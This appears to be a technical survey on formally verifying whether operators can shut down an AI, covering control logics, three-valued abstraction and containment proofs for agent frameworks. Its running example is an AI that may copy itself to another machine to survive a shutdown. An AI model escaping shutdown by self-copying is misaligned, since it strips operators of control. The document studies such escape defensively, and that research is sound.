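Logics of propositional control describe power in terms of which agent sets which variable. In the basic version, as set out in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014), every true-or-false variable belongs to exactly one agent, who can give it either value.

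In the operators' model, m belongs to the operators. Nobody in the original model can change x, which records whether a copy runs elsewhere, but here it must have an owner. If the engineer gives it to the AI, the next state is:

| | A sets x to 0 | A sets x to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H sets m to 1 | 10 | 11 |
| H sets m to 0 | 00 | 01 |

At 10, this is the same as the model with copy. Setting x to 0 has the effect of work or ask, and setting it to 1 has the effect of copy. The engineer only had to ask who controls x and didn't need to think of copying.

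The form also gives the agents powers they may not have. In state 00, the operators can restart the AI, and the AI can start a copy of itself even though it isn't running anywhere. Only the operators' extra powers can make [H]off true when it should be false. In particular, if m belongs to the operators, their switch never fails.

The logic's basic ability operator, ◇_H φ, means that the operators can make φ true by setting their own variables, assuming that everything else stays the same. At 10, ◇_H off is true because the operators can set m to 0 and x is already 0. [H]off is false there because the AI can set x to 1 in the same step. To express [H]off, the engineer has to write ◇_H □_A off, where □_A off means that off is true however the AI sets its variables. Under the logic's definition, H controls φ if H can make φ true and can also make it false, again with everything else unchanged.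 So the operators count as controlling off at 10, but only because x is 0 there, and they don't at 11, where x is 1.

Van der Hoek and colleagues add programs that let one agent give control of a variable to another, partly because agents may join and leave a system while it runs. If the operators give m to the AI, perhaps by letting it manage its own restarts, they no longer control any variable and cannot switch the AI off. The transfer changes no variable's value, so an operator who watches only m and x will not notice it. An agent can give away only variables it controls, so these programs cannot represent an AI that seizes m without the operators' help.

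Such a model is short because it lists n variables instead of 2ⁿ states, but checking a formula against it is harder. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that algorithms can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but all known ones can take exponential time. Allowing transfers of control doesn't raise this complexity.

In *On Logics of Strategic Ability Based on Propositional Control*, Belardinelli and Herzig connect this approach to concurrent game structures by defining a class of them with the same expressive power as the basic logic. They then relax some of its assumptions to obtain a wider class. Models of real systems often need the wider class, because several agents may be able to write to the same file, and the model must then specify whose change takes effect.

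An engineer can also keep named moves and derive who controls a variable. *Value Coalition Logic* (Wang, 2026) proposes a logic in which each variable has a finite list of possible values and takes exactly one of them in each state. The operator [C] keeps its usual meaning, and no agent owns a variable. An engineer could use a variable for the number of copies, with the values "none", "one" and "several", and check whether the AI's operators can keep it at "none" or "one". With separate yes-or-no propositions, the engineer would have to add the rule that exactly one value holds.

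Wang then looks at power over a single variable by treating next states as the same if they give that variable the same value. In the model with copy at 10, this shows that the operators determine m and the AI determines x, which agrees with the ownership above. But looking at variables one at a time can mislead, because operators with one move that guarantees m = 0 and another that guarantees x = 0 may have no single move that guarantees both, as off requires.

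Controlled variables suit systems in which permissions already specify who can write to what. They work less well where an action's effect depends on circumstances, as with a switch that works only if nobody has tampered with it.

### Placeholder moves

Sometimes an engineer suspects that the AI has another move but can't say what it is. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives a way to represent such a suspicion in games where players may not know every move. One of its examples is a war in which one side has a technology that the enemy doesn't know about.

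Ordinary game theory uses one game tree, which all players know. Halpern and Rêgo use one tree for the modeler and others for the games that players may believe they are playing. At each point where a player moves, the model specifies which histories the player is aware of and which game the player believes is being played. In their simplest example, player A can stop and receive 1, or continue and let B choose whether A gets 2 or 0. If A doesn't know about the choice that gives A 2, A stops, even though B would also have preferred that choice.

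Player i may also think that player j has an unknown move at some point in the game. Player i's tree then includes a virtual move for j there, and i describes what would follow as far as possible. If i has no idea what happens next, i must still supply beliefs about the payoffs. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which searches some moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is instead of playing the game out. Player i's beliefs about the payoffs can be wrong, and the unknown move may not exist.

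In the operators' model the placeholder is an extra column at 10:

| H's move at 10 | A plays work | A plays ask | A plays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 10 | 10 | ? |
| cut | 00 | 00 | ? |

A concurrent game structure has no payoffs, so the engineer has to fill in next states. [H]off still holds only if the entry for cut is 00, so the placeholder alone can't settle whether it holds. The placeholder is still useful because, to fill in that entry, the engineer has to find out the worst that could happen if the operators cut while the AI does something unexpected.

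Halpern and Rêgo assume that the modeler knows every move, so the modeler's tree has no virtual moves, and their own construction doesn't protect the modeler from surprises. That assumption fits a security team that has found an exploit and wants to predict what operators who haven't heard of it will do. An engineer who may have missed a move is in the position of a player instead. Halpern and Rêgo also prove that every such game has a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response in the game that the player believes is being played. This equilibrium helps to predict behavior, but it doesn't guarantee a result against moves that a player has misjudged.

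Plans have a similar limit. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) points out that a player cannot write a program at the start to play the whole game, since the player may later learn of new moves and need a new one. A table that gives the operators one move per state has the same problem, because it has no entry for a state nobody knew about.

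A placeholder can also stand for moves that the AI has yet to discover. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) studies a single decision maker who doesn't know all the available actions, and adds an action called explore, which may reveal new ones. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies this to robots, which have an enormous number of possible actions, only a few of them useful. The assumed probability of finding a new action on each attempt determines whether the decision maker can learn to act nearly optimally, and how quickly. Ability claims don't include probabilities, so an engineer who adds explore to the AI's moves should treat every action that exploring might reveal as available.

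### Bounding effects without listing moves

Suppose the engineer knows nothing about the AI's moves and adds a placeholder for each of the 16 possible columns at 10. Then both wait and cut could lead to any state, and the operators can guarantee nothing except what is true in all four. To prove more, the engineer has to rule out columns, and two facts are enough:

1. If the operators cut, m is 0 in the next state. A breaker that removes all power from the main machine could be the reason.
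2. If x is 0, it stays 0. The reason could be that the main machine has no connection through which the AI could reach another computer.

The first fact leaves 8 columns, in which cut leads to 00 or 01. The operators can now guarantee that the main machine is off, but not that the AI is off. The second fact leaves 2 columns, in which cut leads to 00 and wait leads to 00 or 10. [H]off is true, and so is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, because x never becomes 1.

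If the two facts are true, this argument covers every program the AI could write, even those nobody has thought of. The facts concern a breaker and a connection, which engineers can inspect, and neither depends on the AI's code. Similar checks are possible in software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that version control shows the changes a coding agent has made to files, and that people can often undo them. A reviewer can examine those changes without listing the programs that could have produced them.

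Bounding an AI's effects isn't always easier than listing its moves. An AI that may publish only "yes" or "no" once a day has two moves, but their effects depend on how thousands of readers respond. A bound on m and x also doesn't cover private data. To model a shutdown, the engineer can combine two forms by listing the operators' few moves and stating, for each one, which next states the AI could bring about.

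## Abstract models that bound each side's power

The argument from the breaker and the connection covers every program the AI could write, but it uses a model with only four states. The disk, memory and processor of the real main machine together have more states than anyone could list. The operators' model groups all of these by the values of m and x. Engineers call the small model abstract and the real system concrete. A proof about the abstract model is useful only if its result also holds for the concrete system, which depends on how the moves in the two compare.

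### Comparing two models move by move

Alternating simulation makes this comparison for a chosen coalition. Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi defined it for concurrent games in 1998, as de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan note in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (2004). Take an abstract model M and a concrete system L with the same agents and propositions. A relation R between the states of M and the states of L is an alternating simulation for H if, whenever R relates a state s of M to a state t of L:

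1. the same propositions are true at s and at t;
2. for every joint move h of H at s, H has a joint move h′ at t such that, for every reply a′ of the other agents at t, the others have a reply a at s for which R relates the state after (h, a) to the state after (h′, a′).

Suppose that R relates s to t, that φ is non-strategic, and that [H]φ is true at s in M. Then [H]φ is also true at t in L:

1. H has a joint move h at s that leads to φ whatever the others reply in M.
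2. By the second condition, H has a matching joint move h′ at t. Let the others answer it in L with any reply a′.
3. For that a′ there is a reply a in M such that R relates the two next states. φ is true at the next state in M, because h guarantees φ against a. Related states have the same propositions, so φ is true at the next state in L too.

The argument matches each of H's moves in M with a move in L, and each of the others' replies in L with a reply in M. M may therefore omit some of H's real moves and include replies that the others don't really have, but it must not give H extra moves or omit any of the others' real replies. Since the next states are again related, the argument applies at every step, which extends the result to ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ when ψ is a condition on non-strategic facts.

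The monotonicity result for unlisted moves is a special case. Let M be the operators' model with copy, let L be the model without it, and relate each state to itself. Both conditions hold, so any [H]φ that is true in M is also true in L. The relation fails in the other direction at state 10, because cut guarantees off in L but no human move guarantees it in M.

A program can search for an alternating simulation between two finite models by starting with all pairs of states that agree on the propositions. It then repeatedly deletes pairs that fail the second condition until no remaining pair fails. De Alfaro and colleagues note that this check takes polynomial time.

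### Which moves to add and which to leave out

To prove [H]φ, an engineer can use an abstract model that gives H at most its real power and the AI at least its real power. To refute [H]φ, the engineer can reverse the bounds, giving H at least its real power and the AI at most its real power.

| Aim | Operators' moves | AI's moves |
|---|---|---|
| prove [H]φ | only those they certainly have | all those it might have |
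| refute [H]φ | all those they might have | only those it certainly has |

Suppose the operators also have a remote console that sometimes loses its connection. To prove that the operators can switch the AI off, an engineer leaves the console out of the model and includes every AI move that anyone suspects is possible. To prove that they can't, the engineer treats the console as always working and includes only AI moves that tests have confirmed. If each human move still loses to one of those confirmed moves, the real operators cannot guarantee shutdown either.

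A claim with nested abilities may need both treatments at once. The stronger claim ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off has to hold whatever anyone, including the operators, does in the meantime. If the operators have an unlisted move, backup, that starts a copy of the AI on another machine, they can lose the ability to switch it off by using that move. The formula therefore needs a model with too few human moves for its inner part and one with too many for its outer part. Alternating simulation for H alone doesn't preserve such a claim.

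### May-moves, must-moves and a third verdict

De Alfaro and colleagues put both approximations into one model. Their games are turn-based, which means that only one player has a choice in each state. They group the concrete states and then draw two kinds of arrows between the groups:

- a may-transition leads from group g to group g′ if at least one state in g has a transition to a state in g′;
- a must-transition leads from g to a set of groups if every state in g has a transition to a state in one of those groups.

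A must-transition leads to a set of groups because a group often doesn't contain enough information to determine a single destination. De Alfaro and colleagues give the example of a program with three integers x, y and z, and one instruction, which sets x to z. The abstraction records whether x is odd, whether y is positive and whether z is negative. After the instruction, x may be odd or even, because the abstraction doesn't record whether z is odd. The program is certain to end up in one of two groups, both of which keep the old answers for y and z, but which of the two is uncertain. An abstraction limited to single destinations would lose the fact that y and z stay the same.

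The check for whether a player can guarantee a result uses that player's must-transitions and the opponent's may-transitions. A formula in such a model is true, false or unknown. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that if a formula is true or false in the abstract game, it has the same value in every concrete game that the abstract one correctly abstracts. This applies to all formulas of their logic, including those with nested abilities and negation. Adding detail to the model can make an unknown formula true or false. They also show that for a broad class of goals over time, exactly one of three things holds at each state: player 1 certainly has a winning strategy, player 2 certainly has a strategy to prevent the goal, or each player may have such a strategy.

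Their ideas do not apply directly to concurrent games, as they point out. *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems* (Ball and Kupferman, 2006) covers games in which all agents move at once. In its models, each agent has transitions that over-approximate its power and transitions that under-approximate it. The relation for comparing two models depends on a chosen set of agents, as in alternating simulation.

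For an ability claim about one step, this comes down to two lists for each agent. The must-moves are those the agent certainly has, and the may-moves are those it might have, so every must-move is also a may-move. Strategy Logic is a more expressive relative of ATL in which formulas can quantify over strategies and assign them to agents. Its three-valued semantics, as Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues define it in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023), gives [H]φ the following verdicts when the result of each combination of moves is known:

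- true if H has a must-move that leads to φ against every may-move of the others;
- false if, for every may-move of H, the others have a must-move that leads to a state where φ is false;
- unknown in all other cases.

We now treat copy as a move that the AI may have. The operators certainly have wait and cut, and the AI certainly has work and ask. At 10, [H]off is not true, because wait leaves the AI running and cut fails against copy. It is not false either, because cut leads to 00 against both of the moves that the AI certainly has. So [H]off is unknown.

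An ordinary model checker can produce this verdict in two runs, as the tool by Belardinelli and colleagues does. The first run uses must-moves for H and may-moves for the AI, and can only prove the claim. The second uses may-moves for H and must-moves for the AI, and can only refute it. Here the first run, with copy among the AI's moves, finds no proof, and the second, without copy, finds no refutation.

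The claim depends on whether the AI, while running on the main machine, can start a copy elsewhere in the same step as a cut. If an engineer sees it do so, copy becomes a must-move. If an inspection shows that the main machine has no connection to any other computer, the engineer can delete copy from the may-moves. The table shows what happens to several claims at 10, where copied is true if a copy exists and main is true if the AI runs on the main machine.

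| Claim at 10 | Copy ruled out | Copy possible | Copy confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [H]off | true | unknown | false |
| [A]¬off | false | unknown | true |
| [∅]¬copied | true | unknown | false |
| [H]¬off | true | true | true |
| [H]¬main | true | true | true |

The last two rows need no further investigation, because the operators can certainly let the AI run and can certainly clear the main machine, whether or not the AI can copy itself. A two-valued model that includes copy would give the same answers in those rows, but [H]off would be false in it, and an engineer might take that as proof that the AI can escape a cut.

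Knowing that a cut always takes effect before a copy can leave would change the entry for cut against copy from 01 to 00 and make [H]off true. But wait against copy would still lead to 11, so the stronger claim that the operators can always switch the AI off later would remain unknown.

### Two meanings of "false"

Three-valued logics for games differ in when they count a claim as false. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions*, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn (2015) count an ability claim as false only if the opponents can enforce the opposite. In their example, which works like matching pennies, q is true next if the two agents pick the same action and false otherwise, so agent 1 cannot enforce q and agent 2 cannot enforce ¬q. The claim "agent 1 can enforce q" is therefore false under ordinary semantics but unknown under theirs, even though the model is complete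 and contains no approximation.

This definition never gives a wrong verdict of true or false, but it loses some of the information in the model. To an engineer, "unknown" could mean either that the model has a gap or that neither side can settle the matter alone, and looking for more facts helps only in the first case. The definition in *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017) avoids this problem because it agrees with ordinary ATL whenever nothing in the model is approximate. The definition that Belardinelli and colleagues use for Strategy Logic also avoids it. In the shutdown example, both kinds of definition give the same verdicts on [H]off, since copy works against both wait and cut.

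In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) treat may and must abstraction as a special case of a logic that can have more than three truth values. Such a logic can, for example, separate "unknown" from "two sources disagree". They translate questions in this logic into ordinary two-valued checks and find that the computation required grows only linearly with the number of truth values.

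### Refining an unknown verdict

Some unknown verdicts come from grouping too many states together. For example, a model that records only m and x groups 10 with 10*, the state after tamper, where cut has no effect. From that group, cut may lead to 00 or change nothing. [H]off is unknown there because it is true at 10 and false at 10*. Recording whether the switch works splits the group into two, each with a definite verdict.

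Refinement automates this step. The program checks the formula on a coarse model, and if the verdict is unknown, it finds the groups responsible, splits them and checks again. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn start from a model that merges all the actions of agents the formula doesn't mention, and merges states that offer the same actions and agree on the propositions in the formula. When the verdict is unknown, their procedure looks for the smallest part of the formula that is unknown in some group, and splits the groups where it is unknown. If there are finitely many states, the procedure always stops, but it can stop without a verdict.

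Splitting a group can also make a model worse if must-transitions lead only to single groups. Suppose an engineer splits 00 according to whether the AI's files survived the cut, which depends on details that group 10 doesn't record. Before the split, cut certainly led to 00. Afterwards, it isn't certain to lead to either half, so the must-transition disappears and [H]off goes from true to unknown, although the split revealed nothing bad about the system. A must-transition to the set of both halves keeps [H]off true. De Alfaro and colleagues show that with such sets, grouping states in several stages gives the same result as grouping them all at once.

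They also prove that if a claim that something stays true forever holds in a concrete game, then some finite abstraction proves it, even if the concrete game is infinite. This includes ability claims of this kind, and it means that a suitable abstraction exists for refinement to find. The proof groups together the states that no part of the formula distinguishes. An engineer cannot simply compute that grouping, because it depends on where each part of the formula is true, which the check was supposed to find out.

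The verdict at 10 is unknown because nobody has established whether the AI has the move copy. Splitting the groups of states wouldn't settle this, because copy would still be a may-move in the new groups. Automated refinement works when the concrete model contains the missing detail and the abstraction dropped it.

### What the tools have checked

Lomuscio and Michaliszyn worked through a protocol in which a sender passes 32 bits to a receiver over a channel that can drop messages. The concrete model has about 10¹⁹ states. An abstraction with 4 states is enough to show that the sender and the channel may be able to ensure that the receiver learns a given bit. Another with 2 states shows that the channel alone may be able to block the acknowledgement forever. ("May be able to ensure" is weaker than the usual ATL reading, a price that the two researchers pay for faster checking.)

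Their third claim was that the sender and the channel together may be able to ensure an acknowledgement. It was unknown in the 2-state model and became true after refinement. But refinement undid almost all of the reduction, leaving only 2³² − 1 (about 4 billion) fewer states than the concrete model's roughly 10 billion billion. According to Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, no smaller abstraction can settle the claim. How much a system can be shrunk therefore depends on the claim being checked as well as on the system.

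Belardinelli and colleagues tested their Strategy Logic tool on a scheduler, in which an arbiter gives processes access to a shared resource one at a time. They checked whether at most one process ever holds the resource, whatever strategies the agents follow. Someone who knew the system chose how to group its states, putting all states with a waiting process together.

| Processes | Concrete states | Abstract states | Checking the concrete model | Checking the abstract model |
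|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 3,726 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 7 | over 3 hours | 0.24 seconds |
| 9 | 2,817 | 12 | over 3 hours | 29 seconds |

With nine processes, the concrete model had about 5.9 million transitions and the abstract one had 123 may-transitions. Building the abstraction took 1,087 seconds, much longer than checking it. The tool also gave a definite verdict on 83% of 10,000 random formulas about the scheduler. The main claim is a weak test for ability claims, because it must hold for all strategies and so doesn't concern what any agent can enforce. Random formulas are also a poor guide to the claims that matter in practice.

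The experiment stopped at ten processes because the concrete model no longer fit in memory. The tool needs that model to compute the abstraction, even though the abstraction would have been tiny.

*Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) avoids this by working on each agent's description instead of the full list of global states. The user picks a variable to remove. The program estimates which values the variable can have at each point and replaces every instruction that uses it with one version for each of those values. If the estimate includes every value that can occur, any claim about all runs that is true in the smaller model is also true in the original. Jamroga and Kim tested the method on models of postal voting, and *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extended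 it to systems with real-time clocks and a simplified model of Estonian voting. Both versions check claims about all possible runs, so they are suitable for [∅]¬copied but not for [H]off.

Other work deals with concrete systems with infinitely many states. Belardinelli and Lomuscio use the example of a tunnel that two trains share. A controller counts how often each train has entered and, when both are waiting, lets in the one with the lower count. The counts can grow without limit, but the claims of interest depend only on which train is in the tunnel and which count is larger. *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn) reduces programs to finite models. Its tool chooses the yes-or-no questions that define the groups, using solvers that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once.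 *Agent-based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn) adds a way to find new questions when the verdict is unknown, and applies it to an auction with infinitely many states.

Abstraction can also help with checks that no algorithm can do in full, such as ATL model checking in games where agents have partial information and remember everything they have seen. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) replaces such a game with a three-valued one in which agents have perfect information. A verdict of true or false also holds in the original game. If the verdict is unknown, the procedure refines the model, but it may never reach an answer. The method is relevant when operators can't tell whether a copy of the AI is running, because they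 then have partial information.

### One abstract move for a whole program

All these methods group states or actions. When an AI acts through code, a single decision may set off hundreds of commands, so the model also needs a way to treat many commands as one move. *Abstraction of Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Lesperance, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) lets one abstract move stand for a program of concrete moves. It describes both the abstract and concrete levels in the situation calculus, a logical language for worlds that change through actions. The programs are written in Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus. Moves can refer to particular objects, so an agent may have infinitely many moves.

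Lesperance and colleagues use the example of a repair shop with two repair robots, a dispatcher, a shipper and an agent that represents the customers. The abstract move "repair item i" stands for diagnosing the item and then fixing it, and "ship item i" stands for packing it and then dropping it off. Moves that need only one concrete step get a second step of waiting, so every abstract move takes two. In the abstract game, the dispatcher and one robot can ensure that some item is eventually repaired, whatever the others do. The dispatcher, the shipper and both robots together can ensure that the shop eventually ships every item that arrives. Lesperance and colleagues prove that such results also hold in the concrete game if the two levels correspond and several constraints are met.

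Two of the constraints matter especially for an AI:

- Each agent must be able to finish any abstract move it starts, whatever the others do, although it need not control the outcome.
- At the concrete level, agents may perform only steps that belong to the program of some abstract move, and all agents must start and finish their abstract moves together.

Suppose copy stands for the program "prepare, then send". Because the two actions must start and finish together, the operators' cut must occupy the same two steps. The model then has to specify what happens if the power goes off between prepare and send. A more serious difficulty is that the AI must only run the listed programs, each from beginning to end. An AI that can stop halfway or combine steps from two programs violates this constraint. In the repair shop, the constraint holds because the designers wrote the agents' permitted programs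 into the concrete model. For a real AI, something outside it would have to enforce the constraint, such as a gateway that runs only approved scripts.

### When there is no concrete model

Each of these theorems compares an abstract model with a concrete one that somebody has already written down. Belardinelli and colleagues compute the may-moves and must-moves from the concrete transitions, and De Alfaro and colleagues do the same for their arrows. If the concrete model lacks copy, a correct abstraction of it lacks copy too. The theorem still holds, and [H]off is true in both models. A third truth value doesn't help with a move that nobody has thought of, because it covers only moves that someone suspects.

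The main obstacle to abstracting an open-ended AI is that it comes with no short set of rules for its effects on the world, not that it has too many moves. Abstraction works for the tunnel controller, which has infinitely many states, and for the repair shop, where an agent can have infinitely many moves, because a short set of rules determines what every move does in every state. An AI's weights and code determine what its computer does with a given input, but not what an employee does after reading its message or what a program on another company's server does with its request. Jamroga and Kim point out that even for ordinary systems it is often unclear how to build the input model, especially where human behaviour is involved.

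An engineer without a full concrete model can still use may-moves and must-moves, but needs separate evidence for each list. One option for the AI's may-moves is to allow every output that its connections can carry. The engineer then doesn't have to predict the AI, but still has to know what each output can cause. The two facts about the breaker and the connection work similarly, since they limit what any move could do.

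Tests can show that a move exists. If the AI copies itself once during a test and a simultaneous cut fails to stop it, then [H]off is false in that concrete state. It need not be false throughout the abstract group, because a must-move has to be available in every state of the group, and the test covered only one. Similarly, if the group contains both 10 and 10*, a drill in which the operators switch the AI off at 10 doesn't show that cut works at 10*.

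Tests are much weaker evidence that a move doesn't exist than that it does. An AI that never copies itself in a thousand runs may still be able to, so those runs don't prove that an engineer can remove *copy* from the list of may-moves.

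## Allowing the AI any move at a fixed interface

An engineer who can't rule out copy can assume the worst about all the moves instead of examining each one. The 16 placeholder moves in the operators' model represented this assumption, but four are enough: one leading to each state, whatever the operators choose. For a fact φ about m and x, [H]φ is then true only if φ is true in all four states, while [A]φ is true if φ is true in at least one.

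This model is safe to rely on. If [H]φ is true in it, it is also true in any real system whose states the model groups by m and x, as long as the operators always have their listed moves. This includes states such as 10*, where the switch no longer works, because the model already allows a cut at 10 to change nothing. But the model is useless because it can only prove claims like "the AI is off or not off". A three-valued model that treats the four moves as merely possible does no better, because it makes [H]off unknown instead of false. To prove more, the engineer has to limit what the AI's moves can cause.

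### Closing the link

The limit can apply to the AI's interface, which is the fixed set of channels through which its outputs can affect anything outside it. Suppose that the main machine has one network link, and that the operators gain a third move, isolate, which cuts the power and closes the link in the same step. The link is open whenever they choose wait or cut. The AI may now do anything that respects two rules:

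- if the operators choose cut or isolate, m is 0 in the next state;
- x can change only in a step in which the link is open.

| H's move | Possible next states from 10 | Possible next states from 11 |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| cut | 00, 01 | 00, 01 |
| isolate | 00 | 01 |

At 10, the rules allow the AI 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 of the 64 moves, and isolate leads to 00 whichever one the AI makes. So [H]off is true again, even though copy is one of the eight. At 11, [H]off is false. Isolate stops the main machine there but leaves x at 1, so play goes to 01 and the copy keeps running.

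The earlier argument proved more because the breaker and the missing connection kept x at 0 forever. Here the AI can use the link until the operators close it, and a single wait at 10 may lead to 11. So the claim that the operators can always switch the AI off later, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, is false at 10.

A fourth human move, disconnect, closes the link for one step and leaves the power on, so from 10 it leads to 00 or 10. Operators who play it at every step can let the AI work for as long as they like and still isolate it whenever they choose. In ATL this is ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, which is true at 10. It is weaker than the claim with ∅ because it holds only if the operators follow that strategy. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that OpenAI now keeps the link closed during training, a change it made after a series of incidents.

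Isolate has to cut the power and close the link in one step. If the operators cut the power first, the link is still open during that step, and the AI may copy itself. Closing the link first works, but it takes two steps, and the link has to stay closed between them.

Isolate takes away the AI's power over x without giving it to another agent. A concurrent game structure can model this because its table can leave x unchanged. The transfer programs of van der Hoek and colleagues can depend on conditions, such as a request from the agent that is to gain control, but *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) explains that every variable in their logic has an owner. If x passed from the AI to the operators, they could remove the copy at 11 by setting x to 0, and [H]off would wrongly be true there.

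### A proof that covers every action

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same approach to software that people use. An AI agent usually acts through an agentic framework, a program that sends information to the model, reads its output and carries out the requested action. Moon and Varshney treat the framework as a containment layer and prove properties of it, but nothing about the model. They compare the framework to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

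The proof uses havoc, a standard device in program verification. The engineer declares the AI as a procedure that returns a value of type Action but has no body. Because there is no code to analyze, the verifier has to allow for every value of that type. The AI may therefore request anything the type can express, and the framework has to respond safely to every request.

In game terms, the framework's task is easier than the operators' task was in the shutdown case. The operators needed a single move that works against every AI move. The framework receives the requested action before it responds, so it only needs a safe response to each action, and refusing is usually safe. The proof must show that the framework's code always responds safely.

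Moon and Varshney describe the framework by its states, the actions the AI can request and the resulting boundary events, such as the reading of a file. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The safety policy is a condition on single steps, and it can refer to the action, the event and the states before and after. The theorem compares a simple abstract model with a detailed model of the framework, and it has two premises:

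- in the abstract model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever actions the AI requests;
- the detailed model refines the abstract one.

Refinement requires a relation between the states of the two models, and another between their events, such that:

1. the relation holds between the two initial states;
2. if it holds between two states, and the detailed model can take a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action that produces a related event and leads to a related state;
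3. if the abstract step in such a pair satisfies its policy, so does the detailed step.

Every step of the detailed model therefore satisfies the policy, whatever the AI does. For any run of the detailed model, condition 1 supplies a starting state for an abstract run, and condition 2 extends that abstract run one step at a time with the same actions. Every step of the abstract run satisfies the policy by the first premise, so by condition 3 every step of the detailed run does too. The AI can be any function from the history so far to the next action, so the theorem covers an AI that remembers everything and plans far ahead. Moon and Varshney handle random choices by fixing their outcomes.

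Refinement compares all runs, whereas alternating simulation matches the moves of a chosen coalition. Refinement can therefore prove claims of the form ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G, such as "the framework never reads a file outside the workspace", but it doesn't show that people can enforce anything. For a claim like [H]off, an engineer still needs a human move such as isolate and evidence that the move works.

### The PocketFlow proof

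PocketFlow is a minimal framework in which a program is a graph of nodes. The program moves from one node to the next along the edge whose label matches the current node's action. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow's main loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy allows the AI to read only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

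Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, the same language that the MAGS agents used. A model that has read the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does. To prevent this, the step that wrote the safety properties received only a description of the interface and a template. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let that step see the code. Each specification then had to pass three checks:

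- **Resolution:** Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** the proof fails once most of its content is gone. If a gutted proof still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- **Discrimination:** the proof fails after a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney did four runs on two programs, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Every path through the graphs passed all three checks, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Writing the proofs took much more computation, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. They also compiled the verified code to Python and gave it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only permitted events.

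The document program revealed a gap in the checks. Its sensitive action is to add a document to its list of read documents, which may contain only approved ones. The template had fields for tool calls and approved tools, but none for documents. Without access to the code, the language model treated reading a document as a tool call, so the proof still restricted the documents, though under another name. With access to the code, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because there were no tool calls.

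This guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it is formally true but gives no information about the real system. It passed all three checks because they test a different part of the proof, which was sound, and none of them tests whether each safety property ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the list in each property can be non-empty in some reachable state. The original operators' model had a similar fault, since [∅]¬copied was true only because no move in the model could create a copy.

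### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about events in the model, so it applies to the deployed system only if every outside effect available to the AI passes through the interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. In the operators' model, the rule that x can change only through an open link is a condition of this kind. Without that rule, isolate at 10 could lead to 01, and [H]off would be false again.

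Dafny doesn't prove effect exclusivity, which depends on the computer that runs the framework, including its operating system and hardware. The formal model leaves the computer out, along with timing and simultaneous actions. Effect exclusivity is therefore an assumption that an engineer has to support with separate evidence. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox, which limits what the whole process can do if the framework fails. OpenAI also presents sandboxing as one of several layers of protection, alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

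Several other recent proofs let the AI behave arbitrarily under similar conditions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that a hostile model can reach only safe states, assuming that a monitor checks every action and that no action has side effects outside the model. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses a core verified in Lean, another proof checker, to approve each tool call. It assumes that every relevant effect passes through a point in its model and that calls happen one at a time. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, treats the language model as an arbitrary function of what it sees and some random choices. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) assumes only one thing about the language model, that the surrounding software can intercept each tool call before it takes effect.

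All of these proofs replace a list of the AI's moves with a list of its channels. As with the breaker and the connection, engineers can inspect the channels, and the list doesn't grow when the AI learns something new. Moon and Varshney conclude that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a mistake about the channels matters more when the AI is more capable. A weak system may never find a channel the engineers overlooked, so years of safe operation with weak systems are poor evidence that the list is complete.

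Interfaces also change, because people revise what their agents may do. Shivakumar and colleagues show how a harmless-looking change can go wrong. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, a second lets it delete file A once, and the software always uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover A as well. If the agent deletes A, it now uses up the first permission, so it can't delete B afterwards, which the old rules allowed. It can, however, delete A a second time, which the old rules forbade.

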